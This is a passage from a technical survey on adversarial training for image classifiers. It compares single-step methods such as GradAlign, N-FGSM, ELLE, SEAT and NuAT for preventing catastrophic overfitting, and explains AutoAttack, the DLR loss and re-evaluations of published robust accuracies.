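| FGSM | 91.40% | 0.04% | 88.74% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 95.38% | 0.00% | 94.70% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 92.36% | 42.08% | 88.54% | 24.04% |
| PGD-2 | 92.68% | 47.28% | 92.74% | 14.30% |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 92.46% | 47.02% | 87.14% | 31.26% |
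| PGD-10 | 91.92% | 52.08% | 84.52% | 38.32% |

The random start failed here even at 8/255, but GradAlign prevented the collapse at both budgets. One FGSM step is still a weaker training attack than ten PGD steps, however, and GradAlign was 10 points behind PGD-10 at 8/255 and 14 points behind at 12/255, where a network that gives the same answer for every image would score 18.50%.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reports 42.52% and 24.06% for GradAlign on SVHN at the same two budgets, within half a point of the original figures. Other teams had much less success reproducing CURE and LLR.

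### Results on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-50 once per setting.

| Budget | FGSM | FGSM with random start | FGSM with GradAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.1% | 41.1% | 41.4% |
| 4/255 | 30.6% | 27.8% | 30.5% |
| 6/255 | 20.6% | 0.1% | 20.3% |

The figures are accuracies under PGD-50-10. Plain FGSM training did not collapse at any of these budgets, so the penalty had no collapse to prevent and did not improve robustness. The network with GradAlign had slightly higher clean accuracy at 4/255 (57.8% against 56.9%), but a single run is not enough to establish this difference. These runs show that GradAlign can be applied to large images, but not that it helps there.

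### Choosing the penalty weight

The weight λ has to grow with the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion looked for the best value at 8/255 and at 16/255, then interpolated on a logarithmic scale. For CIFAR-10 and a budget of n/255, this amounts to

λ = 0.2 · 10^((n − 8)/8),

which is 0.03 at 1/255, 0.20 at 8/255, 0.63 at 12/255 and 2.00 at 16/255. The SVHN values are larger and vary less, from 1.66 at 1/255 to 4.00 at 16/255. At 8/255, SVHN needed a weight of 2.50, more than twelve times the CIFAR-10 value. On ImageNet they used only 0.01 or 0.1.

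The CIFAR-10 and SVHN weights were chosen on the test sets, so the reported accuracies are somewhat optimistic. The effect is probably small on CIFAR-10, because many weights work. In a separate test at 16/255 with three seeds, every λ between 0.25 and 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy, and 2 gave the best result. With smaller weights, some or all runs collapsed, while larger weights slowly reduced accuracy. However, a weight that works on one dataset may be far too small for another.

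Teymourian and colleagues tested this in 2026 by keeping λ at 0.2 for every dataset and architecture. They added the penalty to FGSM with a random start and used a perturbation budget of 8/255. PathMNIST and TissueMNIST are collections of small medical images. PreActResNet-18 is a close variant of ResNet-18, and WideResNet-28 is a larger network. The table shows accuracy under PGD-10.

| Dataset and network | Random start | Random start with GradAlign | PGD-10 training |
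|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 0.06% | 47.92% | 51.89% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.00% | 25.37% | 27.61% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 0.00% | 9.96% | 29.57% |
| PathMNIST, ResNet-18 | 2.05% | 2.60% | 52.13% |
| TissueMNIST, PreActResNet-18 | 0.35% | 16.23% | 49.62% |

The penalty worked as intended on CIFAR-10 but failed on PathMNIST with all four architectures tested. On CIFAR-100 with the WideResNet and on TissueMNIST, standard deviations of 12.31 and 22.48 points mean that some runs collapsed and others did not. A larger weight might have prevented some of these failures, since SVHN needed a large one. But searching for the right weight means training many networks, which undermines the reason for using a single-step method, to save compute.

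### Larger budgets and longer training

GradAlign prevented the collapse even at budgets of 24/255 and 32/255 when Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracies of 17.07% and 12.93%. Clean accuracy at 32/255 was only 23.07%, so they regard this experiment as a sanity check rather than a useful setting. *Make Some Noise* (2022) also tested GradAlign at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. GradAlign's robust accuracy declined gradually from 51.5% to 14.03%, while that of plain FGSM training fell to zero at 6/255. N-FGSM, which adds stronger noise before the FGSM step and needs no penalty, stayed within about one percentage point of GradAlign at every budget.

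At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, networks trained with GradAlign also remained robust when trained for up to 200 epochs, whereas the random start only postpones the collapse. With longer training, their robust accuracy on test images fell slightly while clean accuracy rose a little. This is ordinary robust overfitting, which GradAlign does not prevent because its penalty only keeps the training attack accurate.

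*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast methods on the same 100-epoch schedule, with averaged weights and label smoothing. Under PGD-50, GradAlign reached 52.87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.27% for the random start and 54.17% for PGD training. It beat the random start by 3.6 points on CIFAR-100 and by 1.5 points on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy on held-out images, so a collapse late in training would not show up in these figures. N-FGSM again did about as well as GradAlign, with 53.07% on CIFAR-10.

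### Vision transformers

Whether transformers need such a penalty depends on how they are trained. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) reported that plain FGSM trains vision transformers without catastrophic overfitting. *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022) applied FGSM with a random start to nineteen transformers from five families and found a pattern of overfitting in three of them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B the same way, and it also collapsed, but not until epoch 43.

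In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) tested GradAlign directly on a transformer. They fine-tuned an already robust Swin-B for 40 epochs at 8/255 on Caltech256, a dataset of photographs, using four methods that ranged from updating all the weights to updating only the final layer. Averaged over the four methods, the best PGD-10 accuracy during training was 53.68% with both plain FGSM and GradAlign, and 53.28% with FGSM with a random start.

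Plain FGSM did not collapse in any of these runs, so the penalty again had no collapse to prevent. Zhao and Bagchi suspect that fine-tuning fewer weights limits how far the network's features can change, which keeps it away from the solutions that cause a collapse. Plain FGSM did collapse at 16/255 when they updated all the weights, but they compared it with GradAlign only at 8/255, so the comparison does not show whether the penalty would help a transformer at the larger budget.

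## Cheaper regularizers for single-step training

GradAlign's double backpropagation makes FGSM training about three times slower, so several groups have looked for penalties that prevent catastrophic overfitting using only loss values or logits. Any such penalty has to beat N-FGSM, which uses no penalty.

### N-FGSM: stronger noise without clipping

FGSM with a random start clips the final perturbation back into the budget. If the noise has already moved a pixel near the edge, clipping removes most of the FGSM step that follows, so stronger noise makes for a weaker attack. *Make Some Noise* avoids this conflict by treating the noise as data augmentation, separate from the attack. One N-FGSM update goes as follows:

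1. Draw noise with every entry uniform between −2ε and 2ε, and add it to the image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the noisy image and move every pixel by ε along its sign.
3. Update the weights on the resulting image, without clipping it.

At ε = 8/255, N-FGSM can move a pixel by up to 24 levels. The root-mean-square change per pixel is √(2²/3 + 1) · ε = 1.53ε, or about 12 levels, compared with about 7 for the ordinary random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation, but that cannot explain why N-FGSM is stable with a longer one.

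The amount of noise needed to prevent collapse depends on the step size. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, a step of 1.25ε led to 0% robust accuracy with noise of up to 0.5ε, but 49.68% with noise of up to ε. With noise of up to ε and a step of 1.5ε, training collapsed again. Gaussian noise with a matching standard deviation gave nearly the same results as uniform noise.

N-FGSM has no explicit penalty, but the noise itself acts as a regularizer. To second order, the average loss under uniform noise of up to k per pixel is

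ℓ(x) + (k²/6) · (ν₁ + ν₂ + … + ν_d),

where the νᵢ are the eigenvalues of the input Hessian. Lowering this average also lowers the total curvature. *Make Some Noise* cites an older result of this kind and reports that the loss surface after N-FGSM training looks about as linear as after GradAlign.

The table shows accuracy under PGD-50-10 for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three seeds.

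| Budget | N-FGSM | GradAlign | PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 48.12% | 48.14% | 51.33% |
| 12/255 | 36.43% | 34.51% | 39.93% |
| 16/255 | 27.67% | 26.64% | 32.22% |

The pattern is the same under AutoAttack, with accuracies of 44.36% for N-FGSM and 44.11% for GradAlign at 8/255. N-FGSM also needed some tuning, though less than GradAlign. Noise of up to 2ε worked in every PreActResNet-18 experiment except SVHN at 12/255, which needed 3ε. A WideResNet-28-10 needed 4ε on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, and a smaller step size on SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255.

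On ImageNet at 6/255, accuracy under PGD-50-10 was 17.12% for N-FGSM, 16.49% for FGSM with the ordinary random start and 0.08% for plain FGSM. At the same budget, Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that the random start collapsed and plain FGSM did not. Collapse on ImageNet therefore seems to depend on details of the training recipe, or on chance.

### ELLE: comparing three loss values

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, penalize non-linearity without using any gradient in the penalty. Their method, ELLE, draws two random points x_a and x_b within the budget around the image and a random number α between 0 and 1. It then forms the point between them,

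x_c = (1 − α)x_a + αx_b,

and penalizes the squared gap between the loss there and the interpolated loss:

E = (ℓ(x_c) − (1 − α)ℓ(x_a) − αℓ(x_b))².

This is the local linearity error that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured on ImageNet, here used as a training penalty.

If the loss is linear, ℓ(x) = a + bᵀx, then ℓ(x_c) = a + (1 − α)bᵀx_a + αbᵀx_b. The interpolated loss is the same, so E is zero. For a quadratic loss, the gap before squaring has size

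½α(1 − α) · |vᵀHv|, with v = x_a − x_b,

so E measures curvature along the line between the two points. Abad Rocamora and colleagues prove that this holds approximately for any loss with three derivatives.

For the earlier one-input loss, 0.2 + 3δ + ½cδ² with a budget of 0.1, let x_a and x_b lie at the two ends of the budget and let α = ½. With c = 20, the losses at the ends are 0 and 0.6, which average 0.3, while the loss in the middle is 0.2. The gap is 0.1, and E, its square, is 0.01. Doubling c to 40 doubles the gap and quadruples E. The slope of 3 cancels out, so ELLE does not penalize it and, like GradAlign, relies on the FGSM loss for robustness.

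A training step has four stages:

1. Compute the input gradient at x and form the FGSM image, with a full step and no random start.
2. Draw x_a, x_b and α, and form x_c.
3. Run the three points through the network and compute E from their losses.
4. Update the weights on the FGSM loss plus λE.

ELLE computes an input gradient only for the attack, and the weight update treats that gradient as a constant. It therefore processes just three more images per training image, and it took about a quarter longer than FGSM training. The penalty weight λ is in the thousands because E is tiny. For example, a gap of 0.01 gives E = 0.0001, and multiplying by λ = 4,000 gives a penalty of 0.4.

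The adaptive version, ELLE-A, applies the penalty only when the loss starts to curve. λ starts at 0 and jumps to its maximum whenever E is more than two standard deviations above the average of all its past values. Otherwise, λ shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The motivation was that in the first 15 epochs at 8/255, ELLE kept E ten times lower than plain FGSM did, even though FGSM had not yet collapsed. The constant penalty was therefore restricting the network for no benefit. ELLE-A raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.78% to 44.32%.

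ELLE-A might react late to a slow decline in linearity, because each slight increase in E also raises the average that the next value has to exceed. No published run isolates that case.

### Does ELLE beat N-FGSM?

The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for a PreActResNet-18 trained for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10.

| Budget | ELLE | ELLE-A | N-FGSM | N-FGSM with ELLE-A | PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
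| 8/255 | 42.78% | 44.32% | 44.81% | 45.05% | 46.95% |
| 12/255 | 27.13% | 28.17% | 30.56% | 30.61% | 33.55% |
| 16/255 | 18.28% | 18.03% | 20.59% | 20.48% | 24.77% |
| 22/255 | 13.82% | 13.58% | 11.39% | 14.15% | 16.26% |

N-FGSM beat both versions of ELLE at every budget up to 18/255. ELLE was ahead at 22/255, but neither network is much use there, since a classifier that gives the same answer for every image scores 10% on CIFAR-10. Adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM hardly changed the results at ordinary budgets. The clearest gain was on SVHN at 12/255, where it raised accuracy from 21.18% to 26.35%.

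The case for ELLE is better in long training. With 200 epochs, N-FGSM collapsed on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 18/255 and above, and on SVHN from 8/255, while ELLE did not collapse in any of these runs. On a WideResNet-28-10, N-FGSM had higher accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 (41.86% against 39.41%), but ELLE was ahead at 16/255 (18.82% against 13.75%) and at 26/255 (14.25% against 0.00%). *Make Some Noise* found only ordinary robust overfitting with a long schedule, but its test was on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, below the budgets where N-FGSM collapsed on that dataset.

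On ImageNet, Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that the penalty lowered robust accuracy at a small perturbation budget. At 2/255, accuracy under PGD-50-10 was 44.54% for N-FGSM, 42.20% for N-FGSM with ELLE-A and 41.49% for ELLE-A alone. At 8/255, adding ELLE-A raised N-FGSM's robust accuracy from 13.32% to 14.58% but lowered its clean accuracy from 43.29% to 38.04%.

ELLE still collapses if its regularization weight λ is too small. It collapsed on CIFAR-10 at weights of 100 and 1,000, and on SVHN even at 10,000. A weight of 100,000 prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 but lowered accuracy at small budgets. That drop is expected, because a network that ignores its input has a perfectly linear loss. Abad Rocamora and colleagues recommend weights between 4,000 and 20,000, a narrower range than GradAlign needs across datasets.

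ELLE did worse when Pan and Yao reimplemented it for their 2026 benchmark and trained it on CIFAR-10 with three seeds. Accuracy averaged 50.74% under PGD-10 but 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. These figures are consistent with two runs at about 47% under AutoAttack and a third at about 3%. In that case, the third run would have had about 47% under PGD-10, so its gradients would have been badly misleading. Choosing checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy would not have revealed the failure. The penalty weight may also have been wrong for this benchmark, because its label smoothing changes the scale of the loss.

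### What a random point can miss

ELLE samples a random pair of points and GradAlign samples a random point, so both can miss curvature that LLR's search would find. How much this matters depends on how many directions the loss curves in.

Suppose first that the loss has the same curvature ν in every direction. The largest linearity violation within an ℓ∞ budget is then ½ν · 3072ε² = 1536νε² for a CIFAR-10 image. For ELLE with α = ½, the average violation is ⅛ν times the average squared distance between the two random points, which is 2048ε². That gives 256νε², a sixth of the maximum, so random sampling easily detects this kind of curvature.

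Now suppose the loss curves only along one direction, which changes all the pixels by equal amounts. An attacker who follows this direction still reaches a violation of 1536νε². But the line between two random points is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, and its average squared component along this direction is only ⅔ε². The average gap is then 0.083νε², about 18,000 times smaller than the worst case. ELLE squares the gap, so this curvature would add very little to the penalty.

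This case is plausible because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an overlap between an ordinary network's gradient and its direction of greatest curvature. A gradient-based search can therefore find that curvature.

An experiment without any training attack agrees with the calculation. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained on SVHN with only the clean loss and ELLE's penalty, and got 5.07% accuracy under PGD-20 at 12/255, compared with 32.17% when they kept the FGSM attack. CURE reached 28.4% on the same dataset and budget without adversarial images, but the comparison is rough because ELLE's result comes from a single run, CURE started from a normally trained network, and CURE was tested with PGD-10 rather than PGD-20. Still, Abad Rocamora and colleagues also conclude that enforcing linearity uniformly is not enough and that training needs information about the adversarial direction.

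They also tried choosing the worst α for each pair of points instead of a random one. This changed the error only by a constant factor, both before and after FGSM training collapsed. But the search covers only the line between two random points, so it cannot detect curvature in directions nearly perpendicular to that line.

Random points still work well enough in FGSM training, probably because the FGSM loss already accounts for the gradient direction and a collapse also makes the loss curve in many other directions.

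### SEAT: the linearity error at the attacked point

Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, propose SEAT, which penalizes LLR's linearity violation ξ at the point the single-step attack finds, without LLR's multi-step search. For an FGSM perturbation, the linear prediction is a rise in loss of ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁. If the loss falls instead, as it often does in a collapsed network, ξ is at least that large. Measuring at a random point might not detect this non-linearity. SEAT can still miss non-linearity elsewhere in the budget if the loss matches the linear prediction at the attacked point.

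One update works like this:

1. Start from a random δ within the budget.
2. Take one step along the sign of the gradient of the margin (the highest wrong logit minus the correct one) plus λξ, with λ = 0.5.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss L and ξ at the new point, and update the weights on L + λξ.

Flooding, an optional addition, replaces the training loss L with |L − b| + b. When L falls below the chosen level b, the update pushes it back up, which limits overfitting.

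The penalty contains the input gradient at x, so differentiating it exactly takes double backpropagation. But Li and Yu report only 1.5 minutes per epoch, compared with 1.3 for FGSM and 3.3 for GradAlign. The pseudocode doesn't specify how they handle that gradient. Their code may hold it constant, in which case the penalty can change the two loss values but not the gradient itself.

The table shows their results for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

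| Training | Clean | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 78.0% | 45.1% | 41.5% |
| GradAlign | 79.5% | 46.8% | 44.1% |
| SEAT | 79.4% | 49.6% | 44.3% |
| SEAT with flooding | 78.9% | 50.9% | 45.8% |
| PGD-7 training | 78.0% | 43.9% | 43.4% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.0% | 49.0% | 46.4% |

Li and Yu say SEAT matches ten-step training, based on its accuracy under PGD. SEAT's lead over GradAlign shrinks from 2.8 points under PGD to 0.2 under AutoAttack, where TRADES is ahead of both versions of SEAT. PGD-7 training did unusually badly in this comparison, with lower accuracy than GradAlign. The table omits N-FGSM, which appeared the same year, and covers only one budget. It also doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the margin loss in the attack.

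The theoretical case for SEAT's penalty is weak. The proof bounds ξ by a multiple of ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁, but it assumes that the loss rises by exactly ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁, which would make ξ zero. It also uses the inequality ‖g‖₂ ≤ ‖g‖₁/√n, where n is the number of input dimensions. This inequality is generally false; for example, a gradient concentrated on one pixel has equal ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms. A journal version, *Revisiting single-step adversarial training for robustness and generalization* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024), again presents SEAT as a remedy for catastrophic overfitting.

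### NuAT: penalizing changes in the logits

Sriramanan and colleagues proposed NuAT (nuclear-norm adversarial training) in 2021. It penalizes how far the logits move under attack. Let D be a matrix with one row for each image in the batch, holding the logits at the attacked image minus the logits at the clean image. The training objective is

ℓ(x) + λ‖D‖_*,

where the nuclear norm ‖D‖_* is the sum of the singular values of D. The attack is a single step from a random start, and it increases the same objective that training then decreases. The first term uses clean images, so adversarial images affect the weights only through the penalty, much as in TRADES. Because the objective contains no input gradient, NuAT doesn't need double backpropagation.

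The nuclear norm treats the batch as a whole. In a batch of two images with two classes, if the attack shifts both images' logits by (1, −1), D has a single nonzero singular value and its nuclear norm is 2. If the shifts are (1, −1) and (1, 1), each is just as long, but the nuclear norm is 2√2 ≈ 2.83. For shifts of a given size, NuAT therefore penalizes a batch more when the attack shifts different images' logits in different directions.

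D is nonzero even for a perfectly linear network, so NuAT penalizes slope as well as curvature. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe this as pushing the network to be locally constant, a special case of being locally linear. The penalty is computed only at the point the one-step attack reaches. If the attack lands on a harmless perturbation, D is small even though worse perturbations exist nearby, which is probably why NuAT can still collapse.

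*Make Some Noise* tested NuAT on CIFAR-10 with its default attack and with N-FGSM's stronger noise. The figures are accuracies under PGD-50-10.

| Budget | NuAT | N-FGSM with NuAT penalty | N-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 50.10% | 51.12% | 48.12% |
| 10/255 | 34.35% | 44.62% | 41.56% |
| 12/255 | 17.54% | 38.24% | 36.43% |
| 16/255 | 3.29% | 29.19% | 27.67% |

NuAT on its own beat N-FGSM at 8/255 but lost nearly all its robustness by 16/255. With the stronger noise, training did not collapse, and the penalty raised robust accuracy by 1.5 to 3.1 points at these budgets. But it lowered clean accuracy from 80.58% to 74.61% at 8/255 and from 63.18% to 52.79% at 16/255.

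Some of that gain comes from trading clean accuracy for robustness, which N-FGSM can do without a penalty. Trained at 12/255 and tested at 8/255, N-FGSM had 50.23% robust and 71.46% clean accuracy. Combining it with NuAT gave higher robust and clean accuracy, so the penalty does help at that budget.

A simpler penalty did as well with less loss of clean accuracy. GAT, an earlier method from the same group, penalizes the squared difference between the clean and perturbed logits. Like NuAT, GAT collapsed at large budgets when used with its own attack, but combined with N-FGSM it reached 51.80% robust and 78.28% clean accuracy at 8/255. At 12/255, the combination beat N-FGSM alone by more than 2 points in both robust and clean accuracy.

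The weight λ that works for NuAT also depends on the number of classes. Teymourian and colleagues found that the usual λ = 4 works for about ten classes but makes training collapse on datasets with more, so they used λ = 1 for those. The nuclear norm may be the cause, because it can be up to √10 times the Frobenius norm of D with ten classes, and up to ten times with a hundred classes and a batch of at least a hundred examples.

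### Newer methods

Methods that penalize changes in the output have remained competitive. They include Pan's 2026 single-step method, which needed resets to averaged weights to prevent some collapses, and AAER, which targets abnormal adversarial examples, the images whose loss falls when FGSM attacks them. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the control, N-FGSM alone, reached 47.77% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. AAER's version for N-FGSM reached 47.38%, and NuAT reached 50.10% at the same perturbation budget.

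Other methods change the attack instead of the loss function. ZeroGrad (Golgooni and colleagues, 2021) does not perturb the pixels with the smallest gradient magnitudes, because small gradients are the most likely to change sign nearby. It avoided the collapse in the tests reported in *Make Some Noise*, but its robust accuracy at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 was 13.06%, less than half of N-FGSM's. Teymourian and colleagues add that its threshold is very sensitive to the dataset, architecture and training settings. MultiGrad, also from Golgooni and colleagues, computes gradients at several random points and perturbs only the pixels where their signs agree. With three points it needs four passes per update instead of two, and it still collapsed in some runs at 14/255 and 16/255.

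LIET, a more recent method in Pan and Yao's benchmark, removes label information during training so that the network cannot learn to infer the label from the perturbation. SORA, a 2026 method by Teymourian and colleagues, puts second-order information into the single-step attack itself.

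## Robust accuracy under standardized strong attacks

Researchers usually choose the attack used to test their own defense, so published robust accuracies are hard to compare. CURE's figures come from PGD-20, LLR's from Multi-Targeted, and GradAlign's mostly from PGD-50 with ten restarts. AutoAttack tests every network in the same way. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran it on 49 deterministic networks, and it lowered the claimed robust accuracy of 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight.

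### Why PGD on cross-entropy can fail

PGD usually maximizes the cross-entropy loss. If zᵢ are the logits, pᵢ the class probabilities and y the correct class, the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + the sum of pᵢ∇zᵢ over all wrong classes i.

When the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so all the terms of the gradient nearly vanish. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so this would not matter in exact arithmetic. But computers usually store these numbers in single precision, where the smallest positive value is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

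Suppose a network gives an image the logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the first is for the correct class. The network gives the correct class a probability of 0.86, and the gradient is easy to compute. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change any of the network's decisions, so it is exactly as robust as before. But the probability of the runner-up is now e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero. The whole gradient then becomes zero, and PGD has no direction to move in.

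Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019). When they ran 100 steps of PGD on the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had little effect. They also ran it on logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000, and this rescaling was enough to make the attack work. Their improved version of PGD with cross-entropy loss only lowered the network's accuracy from 81.30% to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack lowered it to 40.22%.

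An attack can avoid the softmax by maximizing the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. This difference is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image. It still scales with the logits, so extremely large or small logits could cause numerical trouble here too.

### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

Croce and Hein therefore divide the difference by another difference. Let z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ and so on be the logits in decreasing order. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

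DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

For the logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the first class is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. It stays at −0.5 if every logit is multiplied by 100 or raised by the same amount. An attack that raises the second logit from 3 to 4 increases the loss to −0.25. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and becomes positive once a wrong class overtakes the correct one. If the denominator were z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎, the loss would be −1 for every correctly classified image and its gradient would be zero.

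The targeted version replaces the highest wrong logit with the logit z_t of a chosen class t:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)).

The denominator changes for a similar reason. If the target is the class with the third-highest logit, the original denominator, z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎, equals the numerator, and the loss would again be stuck at −1. Replacing z₍₃₎ with the average of the third and fourth logits gives −4/4.5 ≈ −0.89 in the example, and this value can change as the attack changes the input.

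As described earlier, an untargeted attack may keep pushing toward a class that the network cannot be made to predict. A targeted attack avoids this problem by trying each wrong class in turn. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack was stronger than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons, even though the untargeted attack had five random restarts. For example, the LLR network's robust accuracy was 55.46% under the untargeted attack and 52.85% under the targeted one.

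### The four attacks

Croce and Hein observed that the loss under ordinary PGD stops rising after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, so a large number of iterations doesn't guarantee a strong attack. APGD therefore adjusts its steps as it runs:

1. Start with a step size of 2ε, and blend each new step with a quarter of the previous move.
2. With 100 iterations, check progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
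3. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Also halve it if the step size did not change at the last check and the best loss has not improved since then.
4. After halving, continue from the best point found so far.

APGD takes large steps early to explore the whole budget, then smaller ones to refine the best perturbation. But changing the loss matters more than changing the step size. Averaged over the networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the fixed-step PGD variant that was most often the strongest reduced accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR. APGD reduced it to 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with DLR.

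The complete ensemble consists of:

- APGD on cross-entropy, run once for 100 iterations.
- APGD on targeted DLR, run for 100 iterations against each of nine target classes.
- Targeted FAB, also run for 100 iterations against each of nine classes. At each step, it approximates the boundary between the correct class and the target with a flat surface and looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses it.
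- Square, a random search with 5,000 queries.

Each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong classes, so the targeted attacks cover all of them. On datasets with more classes, they target the nine wrong classes that score highest on the clean image.

Any of the four attacks can fail badly when used alone. One network kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy and 0.00% under targeted DLR. Another used the k-winners-take-all activation, which makes its output jump abruptly as the input changes. FAB found no adversarial images for that network, and targeted DLR reduced its accuracy to 32.34%, while Square, which needs no gradient, reduced it to 20.44%. Targeted DLR was the most dependable of the four because it was never more than 12 percentage points behind the strongest attack on any network.

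AutoAttack's result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. When Croce and Hein gave Square ten restarts and twice as many queries, the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, well below the 18.50% under AutoAttack. RobustBench, which ranks networks by AutoAttack accuracy, therefore accepts stronger attacks and attacks adapted to a particular defense.

Stronger attacks seem to lower AutoAttack's figures much less for ordinary adversarially trained networks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) describes a program that builds an ensemble from 11 candidate attacks by repeatedly adding the one that breaks the most additional images per iteration. The resulting ensemble was at least as strong as existing ensembles on all but one of 45 leading defenses. Yet for the ten highest-ranked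 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, it lowered AutoAttack's figures by less than 0.1 points.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

The networks in the next table come from the teams that proposed the methods. All results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The early-stopped network is from *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), and its PGD training ended before robust overfitting set in.

| Training | Network | Clean | Claimed | AutoAttack |
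|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | ResNet-18 | 80.41% | 36.3% | 33.70% |
| CURE | WideResNet-28-10 | 83.11% | 41.4% | 38.50% |
| LLR | WideResNet-40-8 | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| FGSM with random start | ResNet-18 | 83.34% | 46.06% | 43.21% |
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| PGD, early-stopped | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34% | 58% | 53.42% |

AutoAttack lowered all of the 49 claimed robust accuracies except LLR's, probably mainly because Qin and colleagues had already attacked the network with 180 runs of 200 steps each, far more than AutoAttack uses. CURE lost 2.6 and 2.9 points, about as much as the adversarially trained networks from Mądry and colleagues and *Fast is better than free*.

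The results for the individual attacks help to check for gradient masking:

| Training and network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.65% | 33.70% | 34.08% | 43.46% |
| CURE, WideResNet-28-10 | 41.72% | 38.50% | 38.97% | 47.69% |
| LLR | 55.70% | 52.85% | 53.28% | 60.01% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% |
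| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% |
| PGD, early-stopped | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.83% | 61.37% |

Square is the weakest attack on all six networks, leaving accuracy 7 to 10 points higher than targeted DLR does, which is evidence against gradient masking in CURE and LLR. The cross-entropy attack overestimates the robustness of the CURE and LLR networks by about 3 points, which is also normal for adversarially trained networks. SOAR's robust accuracy, by contrast, fell by more than 35 points when the attack switched from cross-entropy to targeted logit differences.

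Not every method that regularizes the input gradient did as well. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2020) claimed 15.5% robust accuracy, but Croce and Hein measured 0.26% with AutoAttack after retraining the network with the published code.

Several comparisons in the first table are between networks of different sizes. The fairest one for CURE uses the ResNet-18 from *Fast is better than free*. On that architecture, FGSM training with a random start was 9.5 points more robust than CURE and 2.9 points more accurate on clean images. CURE's larger network is 5.5 points less robust than the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which is slightly deeper but equally wide.

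LLR is 8.8 points ahead of that same PGD network but 0.6 points behind the early-stopped one. The early-stopped network's small lead could come from its size alone, because it has about five times as many weights as LLR's. (The number of weights in a WideResNet grows roughly with its depth times the square of its width.) However, Mądry and colleagues' network is a weak baseline because it dates from 2017 and used an older training recipe. LLR's network ranked fifth of the 25 that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Three of the four above it used extra data or pretraining, and the other was the early-stopped network.

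### How much came from activation, schedule and depth

Qin and colleagues retrained several baselines, which makes it possible to separate some of these factors. They tested the networks with the Multi-Targeted attack. Its result was almost the same as AutoAttack's on LLR's network, and within half a point of AutoAttack's on the network of Mądry and colleagues.

| Training | Network | Clean | Multi-Targeted |
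|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, published network | WideResNet | 87.25% | 44.54% |
| Adversarial, ReLU | WideResNet-40-8 | 85.58% | 46.89% |
| Adversarial, softplus | WideResNet-40-8 | 85.27% | 49.79% |
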